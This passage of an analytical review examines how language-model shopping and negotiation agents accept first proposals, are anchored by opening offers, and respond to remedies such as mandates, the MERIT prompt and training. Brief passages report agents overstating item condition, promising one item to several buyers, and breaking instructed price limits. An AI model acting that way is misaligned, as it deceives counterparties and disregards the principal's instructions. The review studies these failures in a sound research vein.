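which is $9 for three sellers. An agent that always takes the first proposal therefore overpays by $1 on average. In a third of purchases, the first proposal happens to be the cheapest and the agent overpays nothing. In the rest, it overpays by an average of $1.50.

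With more sellers, taking the first proposal would cost the buyer more, but each additional seller would add less to that cost. The lowest price averages $8.36 with ten sellers and $8.04 with a hundred. Half of the greatest possible saving comes from the second and third proposals.

The marketplace's scoring assigns a value of $20 to goods with an average price of $10. The customer's utility averages $10 with the first proposal and $11 with the cheapest, so taking the first proposal loses about 9% of the utility available.

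A missing requirement costs far more. If a $10 order lacks live music, the utility is −$10 instead of $10, so the mistake costs $20. An agent that makes this mistake in one purchase out of twenty loses $1 per purchase on average, as much as an agent that never compares prices. If half of its purchases lack a required feature, its average utility is zero.

These two losses come from different habits. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents are satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. An agent can do this and still check the first proposal carefully, for example by asking the restaurant about live music before it pays. It then loses only the difference in price. The large losses occur when an agent pays without checking that the proposal meets the requirements.

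Another of their experiments suggests that the price difference was modest. In the "perfect search" condition, the agent was given the three businesses that best matched the request instead of having to search for them. Bansal and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the highest possible welfare there. If it accepted first proposals as often as it did in the test of arrival order, doing so can't have lowered its customers' welfare much. All three businesses were good matches, so the first reply usually came from a seller that could meet the request.

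Taking the first proposal might do more damage if sellers learned to exploit it. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to invest in faster replies instead of better products, and a business that knows it will answer first has less reason to keep its prices low. Their simulation couldn't show whether businesses would start competing on speed, because they didn't learn from earlier sales. In its scoring, the customer still gains something at any price below twice the average, but the shopping agents had the average price in their instructions and might have refused a first proposal far above it. The published results don't show how acceptance changes with price, so we can't tell how much a fast seller could charge.

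### More search results, lower welfare

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model as the number of results grew, even though a buyer with more choice should do at least as well. The researchers suggest that early acceptance is part of the reason. With more results, an agent may write to more businesses that don't suit the customer, so an early proposal is more likely to be poor, and the agent accepts it anyway.

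The table compares the size of the fall with the first-proposal shares. Welfare figures are approximate totals for 100 restaurant customers, and message counts are averages per customer with 100 results.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | With 100 results | Fall | Messages | First-proposal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% | 5 to 10 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 8% | 5 to 10 | 60% (contractors) |
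| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 21% | Over 110 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | About 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% | 10 to 15 | – |

(The falls for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the paper's exact figures, and the other two follow from the rounded totals. For GPT-5, the text of Microsoft's post gives 1,400 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the paper's 44%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

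A strong preference for the first proposal is not enough to make welfare collapse. GPT-4o took the first proposal every time and lost the least welfare, while GPT-4.1 took it least often and lost slightly more. This suggests that early acceptance is not the main cause of the losses, but only three models have both figures. The comparison for Claude is also indirect, because the test of arrival order used Sonnet 4.5 and the welfare experiment used Sonnet 4.

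Which businesses the agents contact seems to matter more. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent few messages regardless of how many results they received, so the longer list may have had little effect on which businesses they contacted. Claude Sonnet 4 also sent few messages, but with a long list it often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

The size of Claude Sonnet 4's loss also suggests unsuitable purchases, or no purchase, more than high prices. The highest possible welfare was about 2,200 for 100 customers, or $22 each, which implies an average order of roughly $20. Claude Sonnet 4's welfare fell by about 1,200, or $12 per customer. Failing to find the cheapest seller could hardly cost that much on a $20 order. An unsuitable purchase leaves the customer about $40 worse off than a suitable one at the same price, so the whole fall could come from 30 more unsuitable purchases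 per 100 customers, or from 60 more customers buying nothing.

Early acceptance could still have contributed. An agent that writes to ten unsuitable businesses and one suitable one will probably hear from an unsuitable one first, and if it pays without checking, its poor choice of contacts leads to a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this account best because it contacted far more businesses with the longer list and usually took the first proposal. But it could also have lost track of details in the long record of its conversations, another possibility Bansal and colleagues raise.

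In the talk, Bansal attributed the fall to agents exploring too little and contacting few businesses. The message counts don't support this as a general explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the fewest messages and lost the least, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most and lost more than either.

### Does early acceptance break the mandate?

Read strictly, the shopping agents' instruction to find the lowest price rules out paying for the first proposal unless no other seller is available.

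However, an agent following such a strict reading in a market of 300 businesses would have to contact all of them. Every agent has to stop somewhere, and its mandate doesn't set how many businesses to contact, so the agent has to choose. A sensible principal might accept either three or thirty.

The case is different once an agent has already asked three sellers for proposals and one has replied. Waiting for the other two costs it nothing under the scoring rules, and the expected saving depends on the price it already has. With prices from $8 to $12, as before, it comes to:

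| First proposal | Average saving from waiting for two more |
|---|---|
| $8.20 | $0.01 |
| $10.00 | $0.83 |
| $11.00 | $1.69 |

The instructions gave the average price as $10, which was enough for an agent to tell a clearly good first proposal from a clearly poor one, though not to calculate the exact saving. Paying $8.20 at once follows the spirit of the instruction because almost nothing could beat that price, but paying $11 at once does not when two other replies are on the way.

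Bansal and colleagues don't report the prices of the proposals, so it's unclear whether the agents in the test broke their mandate. If every proposal had the same price, the agents got the lowest price available, although they had no way of knowing it. If prices varied and the agents accepted high and low first proposals alike, they ignored an instruction they could easily have followed. A breakdown of acceptance by price would show which of these happened.

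A real principal may also want something that the formula leaves out. Somebody ordering lunch might pay an extra dollar to have the order placed immediately, while a firm hiring a contractor would probably expect its agent to wait a day for other quotes. Taking the first proposal could suit the person ordering lunch but not the firm, and an instruction that mentions only the lowest price doesn't distinguish the two cases.

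### Possible reasons for the habit

Bansal and colleagues argue that the pattern may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time, because it appears in both proprietary and downloadable models. But all these models ran in the same software, with the same loop and the same goal. If something in that shared setup encouraged early payment, it would affect every model and make the pattern look universal.

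The models also have similar training. Developers train them to complete tasks, and in this marketplace a payment completes the task. When an acceptable proposal arrives, the agent can finish by paying, while fetching more messages may turn up nothing. A model that has learned to finish a job as soon as it can would behave as these agents did, even if it is able to compare three proposals that arrive together.

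*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a similar rush to commit by an agent that sells instead of buying. In one example, the agent could bargain with three buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An agent without special training immediately pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and ignored the others. That buyer could pay at most $25.40, while another could have paid $40.11. The paper links such behaviour to a tendency in ordinary language models to favour closing any deal over getting a good one. However, the agent chose this buyer for a slightly higher bid, so the example shows a failure to explore, not an effect of the order in which bids arrived.

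### The models covered so far

The evidence for first-proposal acceptance covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. No one appears to have published a rerun of the test on models released in 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current shopping agents. PriceBench tests newer models, but only for the effects of list order.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of newer models in a full marketplace. It simulates second-hand trading among 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, a tested model takes control of 20 of the agents for another week. The five tested models include GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study counts six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as overstating an item's condition or promising one item to several buyers, but accepting the first proposal is not among them.

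One of the six failures involves finishing too early: an agent tries to confirm a purchase before the item's scheduled delivery, or before a planned meeting without having inspected the item. Agents in the original 30-day markets sometimes confirmed transactions without the required evidence. In the later runs, Wang and colleagues gave some agents transaction targets and deadlines. Agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and all five models tried more often to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

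These results are consistent with a tendency to prioritize completing a deal over checking it, but many of the failures were by sellers, and a deadline also gives agents a reason to hurry. The BazaarBench software could allow a more direct test. Its agents can wait and can pin listings to a shortlist, so researchers could use its records to check whether a buyer looked at other listings before committing to one.

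## Is the effect larger in language models than in people?

A high opening offer seems to raise the agreed price about as much between language-model agents as between people, but the experiments differ too much to show which group is more susceptible. None of the experiments on anchoring gave people and models the same goods, opening offers and counterpart. Comparing them requires converting results to common scales, and each conversion introduces differences unrelated to susceptibility. First-proposal acceptance can't be compared this way because research on human anchoring has no measure of it.

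The papers themselves don't make most of these conversions. They are arithmetic on published figures, and rough.

### From utilities to standardised differences

In the meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, an ambitious opening beat a moderate one by g = 1.14 on average. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.73 to 1.55. Takenami and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the seller's utility in each condition, which is enough to calculate d. For GPT-4o:

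common standard deviation = √((0.32² + 0.27²) ÷ 2) = 0.296

d = (0.98 − 0.61) ÷ 0.296 = 1.25

| Model on both sides | Seller's utility, baseline | High opening | Common standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

With 322 negotiations in each condition, correcting d to g changes each of these values by less than 0.01. Their average is 1.36, a little above the human average of 1.14. Three of the four models fall within the human confidence interval, and Llama 3 is above it. The same calculation for the reasoning models that played the buyer gives about 1.21 for o1 and 0.48 for QwQ, so the models' effects range from less than half the human average to one and a half times that average.

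The standard deviations for people and models measure different things. In a typical human experiment, everyone negotiates over the same item, so the spread comes from differences between people. The models bargained over 161 items, and Takenami and colleagues attribute the large spread in their results to that variety.

The published figures for GPT-4o suggest a more specific cause, which is variation between runs. The item-by-item fall in the buyer's utility had a standard deviation of 0.41, close to the 0.42 expected from two unrelated sets of results with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.27. An item's price in the baseline therefore barely predicted its price after a high opening. Most of the spread must come from this variation, which the scoring magnifies for cheap goods with close target prices. With a single expensive item, the spread might be smaller and d larger.

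The baselines also differ. Human studies compare an ambitious opening with a moderate one, but in the models' baseline, sellers chose their own openings. For the apartment, the baseline seller opened at its target of $2,550, already $1,020 above the buyer's target. A more moderate baseline would have left more room for the price to rise. But the instruction to exploit anchoring may have made the seller bargain harder throughout, which would exaggerate the effect of the opening offer.

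The gap between models and people looks wider outside bargaining. On Kraishan's anchoring problems, language models showed an effect of d = 1.89, more than twice the human average of 0.825 in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. But Kraishan used only five anchoring problems, and repeated answers from a few models may vary less than answers from many people, which would inflate d.

### Equal increases in the opening offer

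A fair comparison between people and models needs equal gaps between the openings. In people, g rises by 0.045 for each percentage point by which sellers raise their openings. At that rate, sellers would have to raise their openings by 21% to produce the effect the table shows for Qwen2.5, 28% for GPT-4o, and 38% for Llama 3.

Takenami and colleagues don't report how much higher their sellers opened on average. In the apartment example, the opening rose 8%, from $2,550 to $2,750. An increase of that size would give a g of only 0.35 in people. If 8% were typical, GPT-4o would be more than three times as responsive as people, but if the typical increase were nearer 30%, there would be little difference. We can't tell which is closer from one apartment out of 161 items.

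The pharmaceutical-plant experiment offers a cleaner human figure, because it used one product and a scripted seller. Each $5 million step in the opening raised the final counteroffer by 0.50 of the overall standard deviation. The overall figure includes the differences between the groups, which d leaves out. Since the opening explained 32% of the variance, the standard deviation within a group was √(1 − 0.32) = 0.82 of the overall one:

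d per step = 0.50 ÷ 0.82 = 0.61

The same calculation for the café gives 0.42 per step. For the plant, two steps give d = 1.22, almost the same as GPT-4o's 1.25. But those two steps are an increase of 48%, from $21 million to $31 million.

The people buying the plant had a firm limit of $25 million, and three of the four openings were above it. The models' prompts gave a target price and allowed them to exceed it. This difference may be why the models again seem more responsive. People might have followed the opening further if they had also been allowed to exceed their price, and the models might have followed it less far with a strict limit.

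### Correlations between opening and final prices

Among people, the correlation between the opening offer and the agreed value averages 0.62, or 0.67 when the parties' interests are strictly opposed, as in negotiations over price alone. The 80% credibility interval for such negotiations converts to a range of about 0.33 to 0.83. In NegotiationArena's price games, the correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4. In the rerun by Ríos and colleagues, it was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three exceed the human average, but only Gemini's is above the range.

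These games could produce a high correlation without any anchoring. Suppose every seller opens at a fixed amount above its cost, and the parties always settle halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, regardless of the opening offer. Suppose also that costs vary from 20 to 40 ZUP and limits from 60 to 80, as in the GPT-4 games. A higher cost then raises both the opening offer and the final price, and the rank correlation between them is 0.70, just below GPT-4's 0.72.

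The example shows that varied costs alone could account for a correlation as high as GPT-4's. It doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored the opening, because real agents don't know each other's private values and can't aim for that midpoint. Ríos and colleagues rescaled their prices to allow for the varied costs and limits, but because the sellers prefer round numbers, the rescaling can itself create a correlation.

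The contract negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* show how much the correlation between the opening and final quantity depends on what the opener knows. It was 0.91 when the buyer opened and 0.16 when the seller did. The buyer knew its own demand and opened at about 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Those figures are close to the best quantities of 80 and 40, so a sensible contract would resemble the opening even if the opening had no influence. The seller didn't know which type of buyer it faced and opened at about 60 on average. Neither correlation can be fairly compared with the human figure of 0.62; a fair comparison would use correlations calculated separately for each type of buyer.

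### The advantage of opening first

The same study provides better evidence on whether making the first offer helps, because each side opened in half of the negotiations. Buyers captured 54.1% of the joint gain when they opened and 52.8% when they replied. Which side opened explained less than 0.05% of the variance in the buyer's share, equivalent to a standardised difference below 0.05. In the human meta-analysis, the average advantage from opening was g = 0.42.

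However, people's first-offer advantage comes mainly from negotiations over a single issue, where it averages 0.55. With two issues it averages 0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero, though that estimate is based on only two studies. The supply contracts also had two terms, a quantity and a payment, so the agents' result is close to what people might have shown.

Ríos and colleagues had Claude and Gemini each negotiate against itself over price alone, with the seller always opening and bargaining zones from 10 to 90 ZUP wide. The seller earned more than the buyer in narrow zones, but less once the zone was wider than about 50 ZUP for Claude and 65 for Gemini. If sellers keep choosing familiar round numbers, their opening offers may be high for a narrow zone but low for a wide one. People who open without knowing what the other side could pay run the same risk.

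### Side by side

The anchoring index avoids the problem of spread because it needs only average prices. The students bargaining over a used truck had an index of 0.32, and the three Gemini buyers in the camera test by Oh and colleagues averaged 0.36. If more researchers published their opening and final prices, this would be the best measure for comparing models with people.

| Measure | People | Language models | What makes the pair unlike |
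|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a higher opening on the agreed price (g or d) | 1.14 | 0.93 to 1.70* | The gaps between openings differ; the models' sellers had an instruction to seek an advantage; the models' spread covers 161 items |
| Effect of an anchor outside bargaining (g or d) | 0.825 | 1.89 | The models answered five problems, and repeated runs may vary less than people do |
| Correlation between opening and final price | 0.67 | 0.72, 0.78 and 0.91 | Costs and limits changed from game to game for the models |
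| Anchoring index when bargaining over goods | 0.32* | 0.18, 0.42 and 0.49* | The people had a tip about a rival bid, not an opening offer; the models' results are averages of few negotiations |
| Anchoring index for questions about the United Nations, with anchors of 10 and 65 | 0.36* | 0.13* | The models were small and old, and answered questions about other groups of countries |
| Advantage of making the first offer (g or d) | 0.42 | Below 0.05* | Most of the human negotiations had one issue; the models' contracts had two |

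(An asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures.)

The results in these rows are mixed. Models look more susceptible than people on the correlations and the general anchoring problems, about as susceptible on the price of traded goods, and less susceptible on the questions about the United Nations. Where the models' figures are much higher, the varied costs or the way the spread is measured could explain much of the difference.

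### People and models in the same house sale

One study, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), compares people and models on the same negotiation task. Four OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house, with prompts similar to the instructions people had received in an earlier experiment. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and the prices of comparable homes. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations in ordinary language, and the researchers also tested a numbers-only format.

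People's median deal was $230,000 in both formats, the midpoint of the bargaining zone. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller should accept. GPT-o4-mini settled at about $226,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at about $228,000.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people "anchor" near the middle of the zone and models at its extremes. The paper gives two meanings to the word, however. In the method section, each party's offers are summarised by a curve:

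offer = centre + half-range × tanh(pace × turn − shift)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the curve describes offers that move from one level to another, changing fastest near the middle. The anchor is the centre of this curve, but in the results section it is the initial offer.

The human figures make little sense as initial offers. In the ordinary-language negotiations, the median anchor was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, so the typical buyer would have opened $1,000 above the typical seller. The figures are more plausible as the centre of each person's offers. A seller who opens at $235,000 and gradually comes down to $225,000 has a centre of $230,000, so someone can open at an extreme and still have a central "anchor". The study therefore shows where people and models settled, but doesn't reliably show where people opened.

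It also doesn't measure how much an opening offer influenced anyone, because the researchers didn't vary the opening offers or the asking price. The models' deals were lower than people's, but if models simply followed high numbers more than people do, the $240,000 asking price should have made them higher. Shah and colleagues report that sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against instructions, and a buyer who knows that a seller will take $225,000 has little reason to pay more.

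The experiment still helps in judging the standardised differences, because it shows how much repeated runs of a model vary. In ordinary language, the middle half of people's deals covered a range of $1,000 to $1,700, and the middle half of the models' deals covered $1,400 to $2,000. The paper gives separate ranges for buyers and sellers in the same deals and doesn't explain why. In this sale, at least, the models' prices were no more uniform than people's, so a small spread wouldn't have inflated d.

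### Do agents walk away or resent a high opening?

Among people, an ambitious first offer roughly doubles the odds of an impasse. A similar effect in agents would be easy to miss because many experiments give them little reason to walk away. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Every negotiation offered a possible gain, and both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree, so even a poor share was better than no deal.

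If opening high doubled the odds of failure for these agents, as it does for people, their failure rate would rise from 1.1% to about 2.3%. Researchers would need roughly 1,800 negotiations with each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A near-perfect agreement rate therefore can't show that agents tolerate high openings better than people do.

The study also cites earlier work on language models and on people. Kirshner and colleagues found that language-model agents were more oriented towards agreement than people. But Davis and Hyndman found high agreement rates among people too, in bargaining experiments where one side had private information.

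Some agents accept deals they were instructed to refuse. The prompts told both parties to reject any contract that would lose them money, but 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended with a loss for at least one side. The share was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini. No deal ended this way when the strongest models negotiated with copies of themselves, and only 3 of 1,440 did when they negotiated with each other. A weak model's high agreement rate can therefore include deals that a person following the same instructions would have turned down.

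Agreement is much less common in other settings. In AgoraBench, Oh and colleagues' benchmark, deal rates ranged from 54% to 96% across models and markets. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, only two scenarios produced agreements under every combination of conditions. Researchers could use such settings to test whether high opening offers make failure more likely. If a buyer's agent normally walked away 28% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in AgoraBench's ordinary market, an effect as large as the one in people would raise that to about 45%. A little over 100 negotiations with each opening offer would probably be enough to detect it.

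AgoraBench also comes close to testing resentment, with a market in which the seller has a bad reputation, for instance because of a scandal. When buyers could consider only one product, all five models reached fewer deals in this market than in the comparable one without the bad reputation. GPT-4o-mini's deal rate fell from 74% to 56% and GPT-4o's from 86% to 84%. But the bad reputation was meant to make buyers offer less, and lower offers alone could explain the drop. We also can't infer from an agent's reaction to a scandal how it would react to a high price.

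The satisfaction scores aren't comparable either. People rated the relationship immediately after reading the offer, and their rating fell by about half a standard deviation for every extra $5 million in the opening price of the pharmaceutical plant. The agents in Takenami and colleagues' study completed their questionnaire only after the negotiation, when the seller had usually come down from its high opening. Their scores barely changed, but a person who had just won a large concession might also have felt better than at the start. Asking the agents for a rating right after the opening offer would make the comparison fairer.

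### First proposals and sequential search

In Magentic Marketplace, 60% to 100% of purchases went to the first proposal. Research on human anchoring has no comparable figure, because participants in anchoring experiments never have to decide whether to wait for another seller.

Experiments on sequential search are a closer match. In a typical design, a participant sees prices one at a time, pays a small fee for each new quote, and decides when to stop. Economists have run such experiments with people for decades and have commonly found that people stop somewhat too early.

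"Too early" has an exact meaning here. Take the earlier example, in which sellers' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from $8 to $12. If the best price so far is p, one more quote lowers it on average by

(p − 8)² ÷ 8

A buyer who cares only about money should stop once this saving is no larger than the cost of a quote, c. The highest price worth accepting is therefore 8 + √(8c), up to the maximum of $12.

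| Cost of another quote | Highest price worth accepting | Chance of accepting the first quote |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8.89 | 22% |
| $0.50 | $10.00 | 50% |
| $1.00 | $10.83 | 71% |
| $2.00 | $12.00 | 100% |

Accepting a high share of first proposals therefore makes sense when searching is expensive. With these prices, an agent that accepts 80% of first quotes behaves as if another quote cost about $1.28, and one that accepts 60% behaves as if it cost $0.72. Magentic Marketplace charged nothing for waiting, so by this rule a buyer there should read every proposal.

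This implied cost could be used to compare people and agents, but calculating it requires the price of each accepted proposal, which the published results for Magentic Marketplace don't include. People who take a cheap first quote and reject an expensive one are following a stopping rule, even if it makes them stop too soon, whereas an agent that takes the first quote at any price has no such rule.

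A direct comparison would give people and agents the same sellers, delays and payments, and randomize the order in which cheap and expensive proposals arrive. Waiting would also have to be an equal burden for both groups, because a person who accepts the first quote may be saving ten minutes of attention, while an agent may save only a few steps of computation.

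## What reduces these effects?

Remedies can change the agent's mandate, the model's reasoning or training, or the rules of the market. Researchers have tested several remedies in negotiations, but mostly to see whether agents got better deals. A buyer can get a better deal without being less anchored, as o1's results showed, so there is little evidence that any remedy reduces anchoring itself. Bansal and colleagues measured first-proposal acceptance but didn't test a remedy for it.

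### Instructions in the mandate

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models. Each agent's prompt stated its reservation price, prohibited any deal beyond it, and required the agent to check every price against it. When a bargaining zone existed, each model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When there was no bargaining zone, any deal had to break someone's limit, and buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4% of negotiations and sellers in up to 2.3%. Violations were more common against a tough counterpart. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of negotiations with no bargaining zone.

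A limit rules out the worst prices but still allows any price within the bargaining zone. All the buyers had a stated limit, yet their average share of the available gain ranged from 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47% for o3. For the office chair, whose zone ran from $70 to $110, those shares correspond to prices of about $100 and $91. As a seller, o3 kept 77% of the gain. It opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It also conceded at a different pace, so its high opening may not fully explain its share.

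A principal can also fix the agent's own opening offer before the other side names a price. This isn't enough alone, since the apartment buyers always opened at $1,530 and one still paid $300 more after a higher opening from the seller. A stricter version fixes every later offer too. Xia and colleagues developed one such method, OG-Narrator, in which a formula raises the buyer's offers in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget and the model writes the messages around them. With a budget of $110 and six offers, a buyer would bid $55, $66, $77, $88, $99 and $110, whatever the seller asked. The schedule removes the influence of the seller's opening on the offers, but agreements became much rarer when Oh and colleagues tested it. Six recent models bargaining over a single product reached agreement in 36% of negotiations with the schedule and 96% without it.

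Requiring agents to collect a minimum number of proposals before paying addresses their tendency to accept the first one. An agent might ignore this rule if it is only an instruction, since the agents in Magentic Marketplace were already supposed to find the lowest price and usually paid the first seller anyway. A deployer could have the surrounding program enforce the rule by blocking payments until enough proposals have arrived or a deadline has passed.

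The sample mandate below combines these instructions for the office chair.

| Line of the mandate | Gap it closes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Never pay more than $110 in total." | With only a target price, the agent decides how far to exceed it | Tested in negotiation |
| "Open at $75, even if the seller names a price first." | The seller's opening could raise the agent's first offer | Tested in negotiation only as part of a full schedule |
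| "Raise your offer by at most $5 at a time." | The agent could open low and then concede too quickly | Untested in this form |
| "Ask what justifies a high price. Pay more only for condition or extras you can confirm." | A high opening could change the agent's view of what the chair is worth | Tested in negotiation only as part of a longer warning |
| "Compare three complete proposals before paying, but wait no longer than ten minutes." | The agent could pay as soon as one proposal arrives | Untested in Magentic Marketplace |
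| "You may accept $80 or less at once." | The agent could keep waiting when a better price is unlikely | Untested in Magentic Marketplace |

### Prompts that make the model think again

Most tests of whether better reasoning reduces anchoring use tasks other than negotiation. Huang and colleagues tried six kinds of remedy on their 100 estimation questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three added something to the conversation: a request to think carefully, a piece of background knowledge, or an extra turn in which the model could improve its answer. The fourth was further training on unbiased conversations. The fifth was DoLa decoding, which chooses each word by comparing an earlier layer's predictions with the final layer's. They tried it with two ranges of earlier layers. In the sixth, which they call Anti-DP, the model sets out a standard for judging the question and then answers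 from it.

The table gives the average anchoring index on the higher-or-lower questions, and the share of all questions that met the study's threshold for anchoring.

| Remedy | Llama, index | Llama, share anchored | Qwen, index | Qwen, share anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 34.7% | 0.463 | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 0.368 | 36.8% | 0.470 | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 0.410 | 50.5% | 0.418 | 40.0% |
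| Extra turn to improve the answer | 0.368 | 38.4% | 0.557 | 48.0% |
| Training on unbiased conversations | 0.394 | 33.3% | 0.464 | 37.0% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 0.369 | 37.5% | 0.420 | 40.0% |
| DoLa, higher layers | 0.377 | 38.5% | 0.393 | 38.0% |
| Anti-DP | 0.305 | 24.7% | 0.344 | 40.8% |

No remedy eliminated anchoring, and several made it worse. A request to think carefully and the extra turn each increased the share of anchored questions for both models. The extra turn also raised Qwen's index from 0.463 to 0.557. With background knowledge, the share of irrelevant-number questions on which Llama was anchored rose from 29% to 62%. That measure counts large changes in either direction, so part of the increase may have occurred because the added text made the answers less stable.

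Anti-DP worked best on the higher-or-lower questions, which most resemble an opening offer. It cut the share of these questions that were anchored from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. But on questions with an irrelevant number, Qwen's share rose from 35% to 50%, which cancelled the gain. There were so few questions that some of the smaller differences in the table reflect only one or two of them.

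The results give little support for telling a model to be careful in general, and somewhat more for having it commit to its own standard. A buyer's agent could do this by writing down what the chair is worth, with reasons, before it reads the seller's price. This method has not yet been tested in negotiation. In the closest test, Takenami and colleagues gave their buyers a warning, which removed only part of the loss for the ordinary models.

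### A score for the buyer to maximise

Oh and colleagues tested a more specific prompt in negotiation. It contains a formula called MERIT, which the buyer uses to score possible deals in its private reasoning:

score = 1.0139 × surplus + 0.8812 × bargaining power + 1.1049 × product match

surplus = (budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost)

bargaining power = (seller's opening − price) ÷ (seller's opening − seller's cost)

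Product match measures how similar the purchase is to the product the buyer wanted, and equals 1 when they are the same. The highest possible full score is 3. The weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the one that was better for the buyer. The full score predicted their choices better than profit alone did.

The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it is prompted to assume the lowest realistic figure and revise its estimates as the negotiation continues. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from the size of a seller's concession that a camera had cost the seller about $400. It then calculated that a price of $450 would give it a surplus of 0.5 and bargaining power of 0.67. Without the formula, its reasoning consisted of tactics such as pretending to lose interest.

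The next table covers six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that bargained with DeepSeek-V3.2 over a single product. A failed negotiation scored 0. The last column is the average score divided by the deal rate.

| Buyer's method | Average score | Deal rate | Score per completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.582 | 96.4% | 1.64 |
| MERIT prompt | 1.747 | 96.6% | 1.81 |
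| OG-Narrator's preset offers | 0.997 | 36.2% | 2.75 |

The MERIT prompt got these models better deals without reducing how often they reached agreement. With older models, much of the benefit came from reaching more agreements. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose from 1.354 to 1.841, but its deal rate also rose from 76% to nearly 100%, and its score per completed deal rose only from 1.78 to 1.84. The preset offers produced by far the best completed deals, and for two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they gave the highest average even with failed negotiations included.

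Oh and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b on the dialogues that people preferred. Its average score rose from 0.986 to 1.459 when it could choose among several products, but barely changed when it bargained over one (1.325 to 1.332).

None of this shows that MERIT makes a buyer less susceptible to the opening offer, because the camera test with openings of $520 and $550 used buyers without the MERIT prompt. The prompt could plausibly help, since it directs attention to the seller's cost, and a similar focus protected people from anchoring in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments.

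The MERIT score, however, depends on the seller's opening price. For example, suppose a buyer with a budget of $500 pays $450 for a camera that cost the seller $400. The same deal scores 2.20 if the seller opened at $550 but 2.13 if the seller opened at $520. To score 2.20 after the lower opening, the buyer would have to pay about $446. A buyer that settles for a satisfactory score instead of the highest one could therefore pay more because the seller opened higher. Anyone using MERIT to reduce anchoring could remove the bargaining-power term, though nobody knows how that would affect the deals.

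### Training for bilateral trade

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each attempt (reinforcement learning).

The table shows the larger model's results against GPT-4.1 when a bargaining zone existed. The last column multiplies the deal rate by the share of the gain per deal, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

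| Role and stage | Deal rate | Share of the gain per deal | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, before training | 97.3% | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Seller, before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% |

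Imitation training made the model hold out for better terms. As a buyer, it gained overall despite losing a quarter of its deals. As a seller, it lost about half of its deals, and the better terms on the rest didn't make up for them. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward. Its outcome component was zero whether the agent sensibly walked away or accepted a price beyond its limit. A profitable deal scored higher than either, so the training favoured closing deals. They suggest penalising deals beyond the limit and training against a variety of opponents.

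Training's effect on openings and concessions is less clear than its effect on surplus. Before training, buyers' share of the gain was 15 to 25 percentage points lower on cheap items than on expensive ones. Imitation narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points, even against o3-mini, which was not used in training. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to open and concede in proportion to an item's value, but they infer this from the shares, not from the offers. They also describe aggressive openings and gradual concessions emerging late in reinforcement learning, yet the resulting models captured about as little surplus as the originals.

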